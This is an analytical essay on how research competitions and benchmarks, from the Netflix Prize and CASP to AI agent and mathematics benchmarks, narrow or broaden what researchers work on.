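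The Netflix Prize also produced well-tuned baselines. Rendle and colleagues describe how much community effort it took to get good results from basic matrix factorisation. Thousands of people competing for money tuned the method, so a new one had to beat a strong version of it. Without such a contest, researchers working on standing benchmarks have often compared new methods with poorly tuned old ones. Bauer and colleagues cite a re-examination of 12 neural recommendation methods, in which simpler, well-tuned methods beat 11.

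*RecSys 20×20* (2026), a list of 20 milestones in recommendation research, includes both the Netflix Prize and *Being accurate is not enough*, a critique of relying on accuracy to judge recommender systems.

### Text generation and the argument over whether to compete

Researchers in text generation write programs that turn data into prose, such as a table of temperatures into a weather forecast. By 2006 most of language research had shared tasks, but this area did not. Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz proposed starting one, and a workshop met in 2007 to discuss the idea. Its report, *Shared Tasks and Evaluation in NLG*, lists participants from universities, the US National Science Foundation and BBN, the company that had built one of the speech systems in DARPA's 1987 tests. ("NLG" is natural language generation.)

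The case for a contest was mainly practical. In *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation for NLG*, Di Eugenio explained that a researcher who takes up a new problem must collect and annotate examples, build a system, and then test it, often on people. The first and last steps take a lot of time, and a shared task could do much of both for everyone. Reiter thought the community should try it and see what happened.

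Donia Scott and Johanna Moore were the best-known opponents. In *An NLG evaluation competition?* (Scott and Moore, 2006), they gave eight reasons for caution. They doubted, among other things, that automatic metrics could assess the linguistic qualities of a text. Opponents also pointed out that the quality of a text depends on its purpose. Forecasts for a sailor and a picnicker, for example, may use the same data but share hardly any words.

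Text generation also has no natural choice of input. A translation system starts with a sentence, but a text generator might start with a spreadsheet, a logical formula or a museum catalogue. Teams would have to agree on one kind of input before they could compete, and anyone whose theory required a different kind would be at a disadvantage. A contest could therefore narrow methods even if its scoring were perfect.

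The first contest, in 2007, was on referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object among several, such as "the small red chair". Viethen and Dale, in *Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, called generating these phrases one of the best-defined parts of the subject and therefore a strong candidate for a trial. Systems received a set of objects with their features listed and had to choose which features to mention. The organisers compared each choice with the features people had mentioned for the same object.

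The critics could find support in this choice of task, because the field was full of open-ended problems and the organisers started with one whose answers were short lists of features. But researchers had studied referring expressions for years, so the contest also followed an existing interest. Viethen and Dale thought it was still unclear what benefit such tasks would bring to text generation.

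The organisers soon found evidence against their own metric. In 2008 Belz and Albert Gatt compared it with an experiment in which people had to find the object that each system described. The systems whose choices most resembled human ones did not reliably produce the descriptions that helped people find the object quickly or correctly. Resemblance to human choices was easier to score than usefulness, but it measured something different. Other researchers could learn this from the contest itself because the organisers had run both tests.

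Later contests were more varied. In GIVE, which began in 2008, systems guided players through a virtual building in search of a trophy. Players took part over the internet, and the organisers recorded whether they succeeded and how long they took. There are many good ways to tell someone to press a blue button, but a computer can check whether the player pressed it, so the contest could easily score an open-ended task without reference texts. Another contest, in 2010, asked systems to write questions about a passage. The organisers of GIVE and the question contest included Alexander Koller and Vasile Rus, who had both attended the 2007 workshop.

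By 2017 text generation had contests much like those elsewhere in language research. In one, the E2E challenge, 62 systems from 17 institutions turned lists of facts about restaurants into a sentence or two. The organisers used both word-overlap metrics and human ratings. Neural systems generally had high word-overlap scores, but some hand-built systems did better on overall quality and wrote more varied text, which overlap scores alone would not have shown.

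Reiter (2018) suspected that machine translation systems had evolved to score well on BLEU, a metric based on word overlap. Approaches with good scores won more publications and funding, whatever human judges thought of their output. Text generation systems faced less of this pressure because BLEU scores mattered much less in that field. Reiter suggests this helps explain why BLEU scores increasingly matched human ratings of translations but matched ratings of generated text poorly. Text generation systems that vary their wording please readers more but score lower.

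Reiter called the idea very speculative, and there are other explanations. A translation is tied to its source sentence, so two good translations are likely to share more words than two good weather reports. But the idea suggests that agreement between a metric and human judges can be partly a result of narrowing, because the systems that would have exposed the disagreement have been discarded. A researcher could test the idea by running old translation systems and asking people to rate their output.

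Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) write in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that researchers know many of the flaws in how they evaluate generated text, but that improved methods rarely come into wide use. The problem has become more urgent because older metrics depend on surface features that no longer distinguish good systems.

### Medical imaging and the lung cancer competitions

Medical imaging contests usually ask a program to find or outline something on a scan. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) surveyed 150 such competitions with 549 tasks. About 70% of the tasks were segmentation, in which the program marks the parts of an image that belong to an organ or tumour. Most segmentation tasks used the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the program's outline overlaps with an expert's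 and is the same as F1 calculated over the points of the image.

An overlap score can be a poor guide to what a doctor needs to know. Suppose a patient has two tumours, one covering 1,000 points of a scan and the other covering 20. A program that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,020), or 0.99, even though the small one might change the patient's treatment.

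Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that rankings often depended on details of the scoring. Suppose program A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three patients, and program B scores 0.8 on all three. B wins if the organisers average the scores, 0.80 against 0.63. A wins if they rank the programs on each patient and then average the ranks. Rankings could also change with the choice of test patients or the expert who drew the outlines. If researchers then build on whichever program came first, a field's methods could converge partly by accident.

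The survey shows that competitions concentrated on segmentation, but it does not compare them with research outside competitions. Some of this concentration may reflect demand, since radiologists need outlines for tasks such as planning radiotherapy. It may also arise because an expert can draw an outline right away, whereas researchers who want to predict how patients will fare must wait years for the outcomes.

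In *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina compared the shares of papers on lung and breast imaging in medical oncology as a whole and in AI research. Both shares stayed roughly constant in oncology, but the share on lung imaging rose substantially in AI research in 2016. Varoquaux and Cheplygina suspected that lung competitions on Kaggle had contributed to the rise. Lung scans were widely available through competitions, whereas they knew of only one challenge on mammograms.

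The comparison with oncology is useful because a general increase in concern about lung cancer should have appeared there too. But the largest competition, Kaggle's contest on detecting lung cancer, which offered $1 million in prizes, opened in January 2017, so it could have sustained the rise but not started it. A smaller contest, LUNA16, ran in 2016 on scans that had already been public for several years. Deep learning was also reaching medical imaging at about this time, and researchers who wanted to try it would naturally have chosen a disease with data ready to download.

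Breast imaging provides a rough check on whether prizes or data mattered more. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2017 mammogram challenge that also offered about $1 million. Its organisers kept the images private and ran the teams' programs on them, so other researchers had no collection to download when it ended. If prize money alone attracted researchers to a disease, this contest should also have increased the share of AI papers on breast imaging. The contrast suggests that a contest affects a field mainly through the data it leaves behind, although a comparison of two diseases can't establish this.

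It is also unclear whether research on other diseases declined. Varoquaux and Cheplygina measured shares of a fast-growing literature, so the number of papers on breast imaging may have risen even if their share fell.

A rule change in 2018 affected researchers' methods more than their choice of problems. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon gave teams ten segmentation tasks on different parts of the body, but kept three of them back until the teams had finished their designs, so a program tuned to the peculiarities of one dataset would do badly. The winner, nnU-Net, configured itself automatically for each new dataset, and researchers have since used it widely on many organs. Each entry had to solve a broader range of problems than before, but all ten tasks still involved outlining structures in medical images.

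### Protein structure as a counterexample

Proteins are long chains of smaller molecules called amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. The shape largely determines what a protein does. Biologists could read the sequence of amino acids in a chain fairly easily, but finding its shape by experiment could take years. For about half a century, predicting the shape from the sequence was one of the major problems in biology.

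Protein structure prediction is also easy to score. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet published, and give teams only the sequences. Each team submits the predicted positions of the atoms, and a program measures how much of the chain lies close to its true position. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and in 2020 a new version came close to the accuracy of experiments on most of the proteins.

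CASP is therefore a counterexample to the claim that competitions with automatic scoring can only support shallow or short-term work. Scientists competed for 26 years to make predictions that a computer could score in seconds. The contest also had power over the field. Richard and colleagues describe it as the accepted forum for assessing prediction methods, so researchers who wanted formal recognition more or less had to enter.

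Several features of the protein-structure contest probably helped. The score measured nearly what biologists wanted, since a prediction with its atoms in the right places is a correct structure. A partly correct structure earned partial credit, so teams could see progress before anyone solved the problem. Each round used new proteins, so nobody could tune a system to the same test for years, as researchers did with ImageNet. A protein that folds into one stable shape also has a right answer, whereas two experts may disagree about the edge of a tumour and two customers about a film.

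Methods also stayed varied for a long time. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe Foldit, a computer game in which players fold proteins by hand. It grew out of a project that used volunteers' computers, after some volunteers noticed that they could see better structures than the software was finding. Foldit's 57,000 players matched or beat the computed solutions on some problems. The scoring rule did not favour a particular method in advance, but methods converged after 2020, and most of the leading entries in 2022 built on AlphaFold.

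CASP left out problems that could not be scored against experimental structures. Those structures usually show a protein in a single fixed shape, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and some have no stable shape at all. The contest also scored only the final shape, so a system could place every atom correctly without explaining how the protein changes shape or how it folds, which is a long-standing question in its own right.

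Other contests cover some neighbouring problems, including how proteins bind to one another (CAPRI) and what they do (CAFA). After AlphaFold's success, CASP's organisers dropped some older categories in 2022 and added others, including RNA structures, how small molecules bind to proteins, and proteins with several alternative shapes. Solving the main problem thus led them to widen the range of tasks. A field is less likely to do this while its old benchmark can still distinguish better systems from worse ones. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold also seems to have widened basic research outside the contest.

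It is harder to judge how much credit CASP deserves. Stolovitzky and colleagues say it played a pivotal role, but several of them run scientific challenges themselves. AlphaFold was also trained on a public archive of structures that experimenters had been building since the 1970s, and it had a large company's money and computing power behind it. Without the contest, DeepMind might have built much the same system, but biologists would have had more reason to doubt it.

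### Task design and narrowing

The four cases differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

| Case | What organisers scored | Source of the answers | How the rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Error in predicted star ratings | Customers' past ratings | Ranking measures replaced rating error, mostly on past data |
| Text generation | Similarity to human choices, later also players' success | People's descriptions and actions | Tasks and measures became more varied |
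| Medical imaging | Overlap with an outline | Experts' drawings | One entry had to handle several organs |
| Protein structure | Distance from measured positions | New experiments for each round | Organisers added new kinds of structure |

Narrowing seems most harmful where the score is a poor measure of the goal. A perfect score at CASP would have meant solving structure prediction, whereas Netflix would still have had to decide what to show its customers after a perfect score in the Netflix Prize. This suggests asking of any proposed contest what people would still need after a team got the best possible score.

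Reusable test data also makes it cheaper to continue with an old question than to ask a new one. CASP needed new experiments for every round and GIVE needed new players, whereas the Netflix ratings and the lung scans were fixed collections that anyone could keep using. Richard and colleagues report that a 2020 contest on running a power grid cost 390,000 euros: 70,000 for data, 120,000 for engineering, 170,000 for design and scientific advice, and 30,000 for prizes, travel and a conference. Someone who reuses an existing dataset avoids most of the first three costs, which total 360,000 euros.

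Organisers also select their problems before anyone competes. Stolovitzky and colleagues advise them to choose a conceptually straightforward question with enough good data and a hidden set of correct answers. They acknowledge that not every question suits the format, and that many interesting ones lack data. The advice is sensible for any one organiser, but if all of them follow it, the same kinds of question will be missing from every contest. The range of questions can still grow. The DREAM challenges, a series in biology and medicine, began with working out which genes control one another and later expanded into patient care.

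The ranking may also miss a contest's most valuable result. Stolovitzky and colleagues recall that in 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest between two points. All five solutions were correct, so a scorer would have declared a tie. But the method of Bernoulli's brother Jakob helped lead to a new branch of mathematics, the calculus of variations. The Netflix Prize also ended in a tie, which Netflix broke by submission time. By then the company was already using matrix factorisation, a method from the contest's first year that owed much to a blog post.

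Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. The contest whose score was closest to its goal also had new test data, had answers taken from nature and ran for many years, so any of these could explain why it turned out well. The cases are also famous, and were chosen because somebody wrote about them. Maier-Hein and colleagues counted 150 competitions in medical imaging alone, and most have no published history.

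A competition's reputation can also depend on when people judge it. In 2014, CASP had run for twenty years without a solution to its main problem. A critic then could have used the same facts about its design to describe a field that kept returning to one scoreboard while questions about how proteins move and fold went unscored.

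## Comparing benchmarks with the work people need done

The protein contest scored roughly what biologists wanted, but the Netflix Prize score was a poor guide to what viewers wanted. Researchers can make the same comparison for hundreds of benchmarks at once if they have an independent list of what people need. Two groups have done this, one with a list of tasks that doctors would like a computer to take over and the other with the US government's catalogue of occupations. Both found large gaps in what the benchmarks cover, but only some of those gaps are in work that is hard to score.

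### What doctors want automated

Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs*, searched the medical and computing literature and contest websites for datasets of clinical and biomedical language. They found 450, of which 205 counted as benchmarks, meaning that other researchers could obtain the data and the creators had explained how to evaluate a system on it. Two medically trained team members judged how each benchmark related to clinical work. Of the 135 they considered clinically relevant, 117 tested only a technical step, such as extracting information from clinical documents, and 18 tested something that clinicians or patients need, such as an answer to a question about an X-ray.

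An earlier study had collected thousands of ratings from healthcare experts on which activities they would most like to automate. Blagec and colleagues took the 15 highest-rated activities that language software could help with and counted the benchmarks for each. The table shows seven of these activities.

| Rank | Activity | Benchmarks that test it | Benchmarks that test a related skill |
|---|---|---|---|
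| 1 | Write reports or evaluations | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Enter patient or treatment data | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Develop treatment plans | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Process billing information | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | Review professional literature | 4 | 9 |
| 14 | Gather information from patient histories | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | Process X-rays or other images | 9 | 24 |

Eleven of the 15 activities had no benchmark that tested them. Processing images, the least wanted of the 15, had the most.

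Difficulty of scoring doesn't explain this pattern well. A computer can easily check whether a program has put a blood pressure reading in the right field, chosen the right billing code or booked a free appointment, yet no benchmark tested any of these tasks. Report writing is open-ended, and it had three benchmarks. Blagec and colleagues put more weight on privacy. Administrative work uses hospital records, and outsiders could obtain only about half of the 450 datasets, even counting those that required registration or a written request. They also suspect that researchers give priority to tasks that directly affect treatment, and they note that creating benchmarks is expensive and poorly rewarded.

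This study's findings are fairly favorable to shared tasks. Eleven of the 18 benchmarks closest to real needs came from contests run by the Text REtrieval Conference and CLEF. Contests may be overrepresented, because Blagec and colleagues looked for them specifically, and there is no count of how many of the 117 technical benchmarks came from contests. Still, critics of shared tasks would probably not have expected contests to supply most of the clinically useful tests. Some of the tests were unrealistic. For example, one dataset of medical images included the question "What is not pictured in this image?"

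The search ended in November 2020, so these counts describe the field before chatbots were widely used. They cover only language tasks, so they leave out most medical-imaging competitions. They also leave out tests that hospitals run privately on their own records, so some of the neglected activities may have had more attention than the table shows.

### AI agents and the job market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a much broader standard, the US government's O\*NET database of occupations, to study benchmarks for AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by using a web browser. Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and had a language model classify a sample of 10,288 tasks. The classification used O\*NET's 23 families of occupations and 41 skills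 defined from O\*NET, such as getting information. People who checked some of the classifications agreed with about nine in ten.

The tasks covered 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills, though this measure is generous because a single task is enough to cover a family. Most of the effort went into computer and mathematical work (mainly programming), which Wang and colleagues estimate at 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the classified examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%, although at least 70% of the work in each of these families is digital. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominated the benchmarks. They make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it depends on them. Few tasks involved dealing with other people.

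A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover a wider range of work. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, covered two job families. GDPval, which has 220 tasks taken from professional work, covered 11 families and 24 skills.

Employment is only a rough measure of need. A set of benchmarks that matched the job market would contain many tasks about serving food, which few people want a computer to do. Programming also affects other occupations, since software does part of their work. The doctors' ratings measure need more closely because they record what people want help with, not just how they spend their time.

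Wang and colleagues also left out benchmarks with single-answer questions, such as multiple-choice tests. They acknowledge that these simpler tests already cover many of the neglected fields well, so the gap they found is in tests of whole pieces of work. They write that the popular skills "crowd out" others, but they measured shares at only one time, so their data cannot show that work on anything has declined.

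They conclude that convenience drives the choice of benchmarks, because developers favour work that is easy to describe in instructions and to verify. This is plausible, but they did not classify the benchmarks by how hard the results are to check. Benchmark builders are usually programmers, and they can take material from public code repositories. Legal files and management records are mostly confidential, like the hospital records in the clinical study. Coding tools also sell well. Any of these factors could produce the same pattern.

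### What researchers and practitioners say

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed with about 32 contested statements. Eighty-eight per cent agreed that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks.

The 88% figure comes from 327 people, about 5% of those who had published enough to qualify for the survey. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main society, and more than a third of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. People with complaints may also be more likely to answer questions about controversies, so the true figure could be well below 88%.

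The statement also combines several complaints. Someone tired of papers about gains of a tenth of a point would agree with it, and so would someone who thinks the field neglects open-ended problems. Another question dealt more directly with the choice of problems. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% of respondents chose problem formulation and task design, more than chose bigger datasets and faster hardware, better algorithms, or better data collection.

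Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer. On average, they expected 65% to agree about benchmarks, but 88% did. This could help explain why a practice continues when most people dislike it. A researcher who believes that reviewers care about benchmarks will write for those reviewers, even if the reviewers privately have the same doubts. The error is also a reason for caution about insiders' impressions in general, since people who misjudge their colleagues' opinions by this much may also misjudge what their colleagues are working on.

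The 2017 survey *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* asked people which contests they had entered and what their experience had been. About 66% said they tended to tune their systems to the contest's metric rather than to real uses, and 40% said they always did. Several explained that they entered to do well. Others pointed out that some tasks have no obvious real use. These answers are good evidence of how people work once they have entered a contest, because respondents were describing their own behaviour.

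The survey had no question about whether contests narrow research, but some of the written comments are relevant. One respondent feared that when funding depends on winning, participants chase high scores instead of exploring new ideas. Others praised contests for encouraging them to do further research on the same topic. If that is common, a contest may influence what people study long after it ends, which would help neglected topics but also entrench popular ones. The survey is also evidence that entry barriers matter. Some respondents had withdrawn from contests because entry was too onerous or the data were too hard to obtain, and 81% thought that well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage.

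Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight researchers, eight people who worked on or invested in products, and three who worked on policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers could be satisfied with a higher score alone, and one said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not be published. For people in product and policy work, a low score could prevent a model's release, but a high one rarely persuaded them to release it. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

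Interviewees' satisfaction with benchmarks depended on how closely the metric matched their goal. Those working on speech recognition were fairly content because word error rate measures roughly what they want. A medical AI researcher had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. Several interviewees had built their own tests, so public benchmarks probably understate the range of what companies evaluate. The medical AI researcher also said that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem, which fits the view that contests influence a field through the data they leave behind.

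Somebody who tunes a system to a metric knows why, so opinions can show how people understand their incentives, which a count of papers cannot. But participants cannot observe what the field would have studied without contests, even if hundreds of them agree about it.

### Grading work that has no answer key

Most of the evidence about shared tasks comes from a time when organisers could score labels and numbers easily but needed people to judge anything longer. Language models now write essays, programs and whole projects, and developers have four main ways to grade this work.

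Program tests are the simplest. The grader runs the submitted code on a set of inputs and checks the results. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the tests might include an empty list, a list with repeated numbers and a very long one. Thousands of different programs could pass, yet grading them needs no human judge. The same method works outside programming whenever a computer can check the result, such as an order placed in an online shop. But tests miss whatever their writer did not think of. A program can pass them all and still be unreadable, or solve a problem that nobody needs solved.

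Proof checkers similarly make any precisely stated theorem scorable, however hard it is to prove. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the rules. This check is mechanical even if the proof took centuries to find. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. It also can't distinguish an illuminating proof from a baffling one.

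Human preference needs no reference answer at all. People see two anonymous responses to the same request and choose the better one. A statistical model then turns thousands of such choices into a rating for each system. In a common version, the probability that system A beats system B depends on the difference between their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

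When voters compare systems in pairs and the results are converted to Elo ratings, a system that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time. Organisers could use this method to run a contest in writing letters of condolence. They would learn which letters the voters preferred, but those may not be the letters that would comfort someone in mourning. Voters may also reward a confident tone, and they cannot reliably judge answers on subjects they don't know.

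Model graders replace the voters with a language model, usually working from a list of criteria. For the letter, the criteria might be that it names the person who died, avoids giving advice and offers some specific help. This is cheap enough to repeat for every entry. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees built a system in which experts could change the criteria and immediately see how the grades changed. But a letter can meet every criterion and still be cold, and Hardt's warning that such graders give higher scores to output like their own applies here too.

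With these methods, the form of the answer matters much less than it did in the SemEval years. It is now more useful to sort work by whether a program can verify it, a person or a model can judge it with some error, or its value becomes clear only years later.

### Does effort gather where answers can be verified?

Developers now have another reason to prefer tasks that can be scored automatically, because a program that scores answers can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. A test suite or proof checker can score millions of attempts, more than any company could ask people to judge. An automatically scored task is therefore more useful to a developer than an equally important one that needs human judgement, even if nobody publishes a ranking.

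This is a reason to expect effort to concentrate on code and mathematics. The agent benchmarks fit that expectation, but other factors, such as public data and strong demand for coding tools, could also explain them. A fairer comparison would hold those factors constant and vary only how easy the work is to verify.

Software development comes close to a fair test of whether verifiable answers attract effort, because writing a program to a specification and deciding what it should do are parts of the same job, with the same public repositories and customers. *SLR-Eval* found that nearly all the coding benchmarks that leading developers report test writing to a specification, and none test deciding what the program should do. This is the best evidence for the claim, though it covers only one field. In the clinical study, billing and data entry had few benchmarks or none, even though they are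 easy to verify, because the data were private. Verifiable answers therefore seem to attract effort mainly where researchers can also get the data.

### Paid projects with human judges

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test case for whether open-ended work can attract research effort too. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. People compare each result with a human professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

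A leading developer chose to publicise its score on a test that no program can grade, and scores on it rose quickly. This counts against the idea that open-ended problems stagnate because they lack an automatic metric. Developers pursue a higher human-graded score if they think customers care about it.

The size of the jump can be misleading because the index only records whether each project meets a professional's standard. If an agent's work on 40 of 100 projects improves from slightly below that standard to slightly above it, the score rises by 40 points, although a client might barely notice the difference. An earlier improvement on the same projects, from useless to almost acceptable, would not have changed the score. The index is good at showing when agents can substitute for a freelancer, but less good at showing how fast they improved before then.

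The projects are also less varied than the job market. The nine that Wang and colleagues classified covered five of the 23 job families and seven of the 41 skills, although a fuller set would probably cover more. Clients decide what to commission before a freelance project begins, so the index leaves out that decision, as the coding benchmarks do.

It is unclear how developers achieved the gains. They may have trained their agents largely on tasks that programs can check, such as coding and using software, and found that the skills carried over to work for clients. In that case, concentrating on verifiable tasks would have helped with open-ended ones, as when $s$ is negative in the model of a researcher who divides time between two kinds of work. If they instead paid people to judge large numbers of projects, the gains would show only that developers can overcome the cost of human grading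 by spending enough money.

### Famous problems as benchmarks

Mathematics is the hardest case for both sides of the argument because its problems can be easily scored and long-term. Proofs are among the easiest answers to verify, but the famous open problems have occupied mathematicians for decades or centuries.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Hong (2026) reports in *AI Problem-Solving Threatens Human Intellectual Activity*, a Korean news report, that thousands of agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. This example challenges the claim that competing for verifiable results leads only to shallow, short-term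 work.

Within about a week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected. They wrote in Tao and others' *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems "as a benchmark" is harming the subject. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

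Their argument depends on the fact that a famous unsolved problem could usually be solved only with a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of new understanding. Other mathematicians then discussed the proof and simplified it until, ideally, it could appear in a textbook. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, solving and understanding helped each other, so rewarding solutions also produced more understanding. If AI can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, the two may start to compete. The medallists fear a mass production of "true/false" statements without enough mathematicians willing to develop the ideas behind them.

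The medallists also complain that the race to announce results leaves no time to explain the new methods or cite earlier work. Hong's report describes one such dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released related results shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing of their work and had imitated an approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to it.

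The September declaration was more than a reaction to losing one famous problem, because mathematicians had already raised similar concerns. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. Michael Harris, one of the people behind it, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that company publicity was spreading a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

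Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, opens *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with a story that nevertheless illustrates what a score can miss. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says in part that two cubes cannot add up to a third. He wrote out the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those. Starting from 1, 8, 27 and 64, this gives 7, 19 and 37, then 12 and 18, and finally 6. He noticed that repeating the process on any sequence of $n$th powers eventually gives the constant $n!$, which is 6 for cubes. A proof checker would have given his attempt at the theorem no credit, but he learned a lot from it. The medallists who signed similarly note that students often work on problems chosen mainly to develop their skills.

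In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully digested, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks AI proofs could usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. The classification proof shows that mathematics can function with some proofs that few people understand, but the medallists are concerned about what happens when such proofs become the norm.

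M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but puts much of the blame on universities and journals. Departments count papers and postdocs compete on publication lists, so mathematicians were rewarding output long before AI companies arrived. Doğan finds it strange to build such a system over decades and then blame machines for doing well in it. He also questions the assumption that AI will excel only at proving theorems. An AI that could explain its proofs well would weaken the medallists' case considerably.

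The medallists know very well what mathematicians value, but their prediction about harm is harder to assess. They give no figures, and a few months is too short for students to change course or for a subject to lose direction. Part of the prediction could be checked later by seeing whether mathematicians simplify AI proofs and reuse their methods as often as they did with earlier breakthroughs. Another part of the concern does not depend on the prediction. An open problem can be solved for the first time only once, whereas a dataset can serve as a test again after somebody wins. Companies that compare their models on famous problems therefore use up problems that mathematicians had relied on as landmarks and as a reason for young people to take up the subject.
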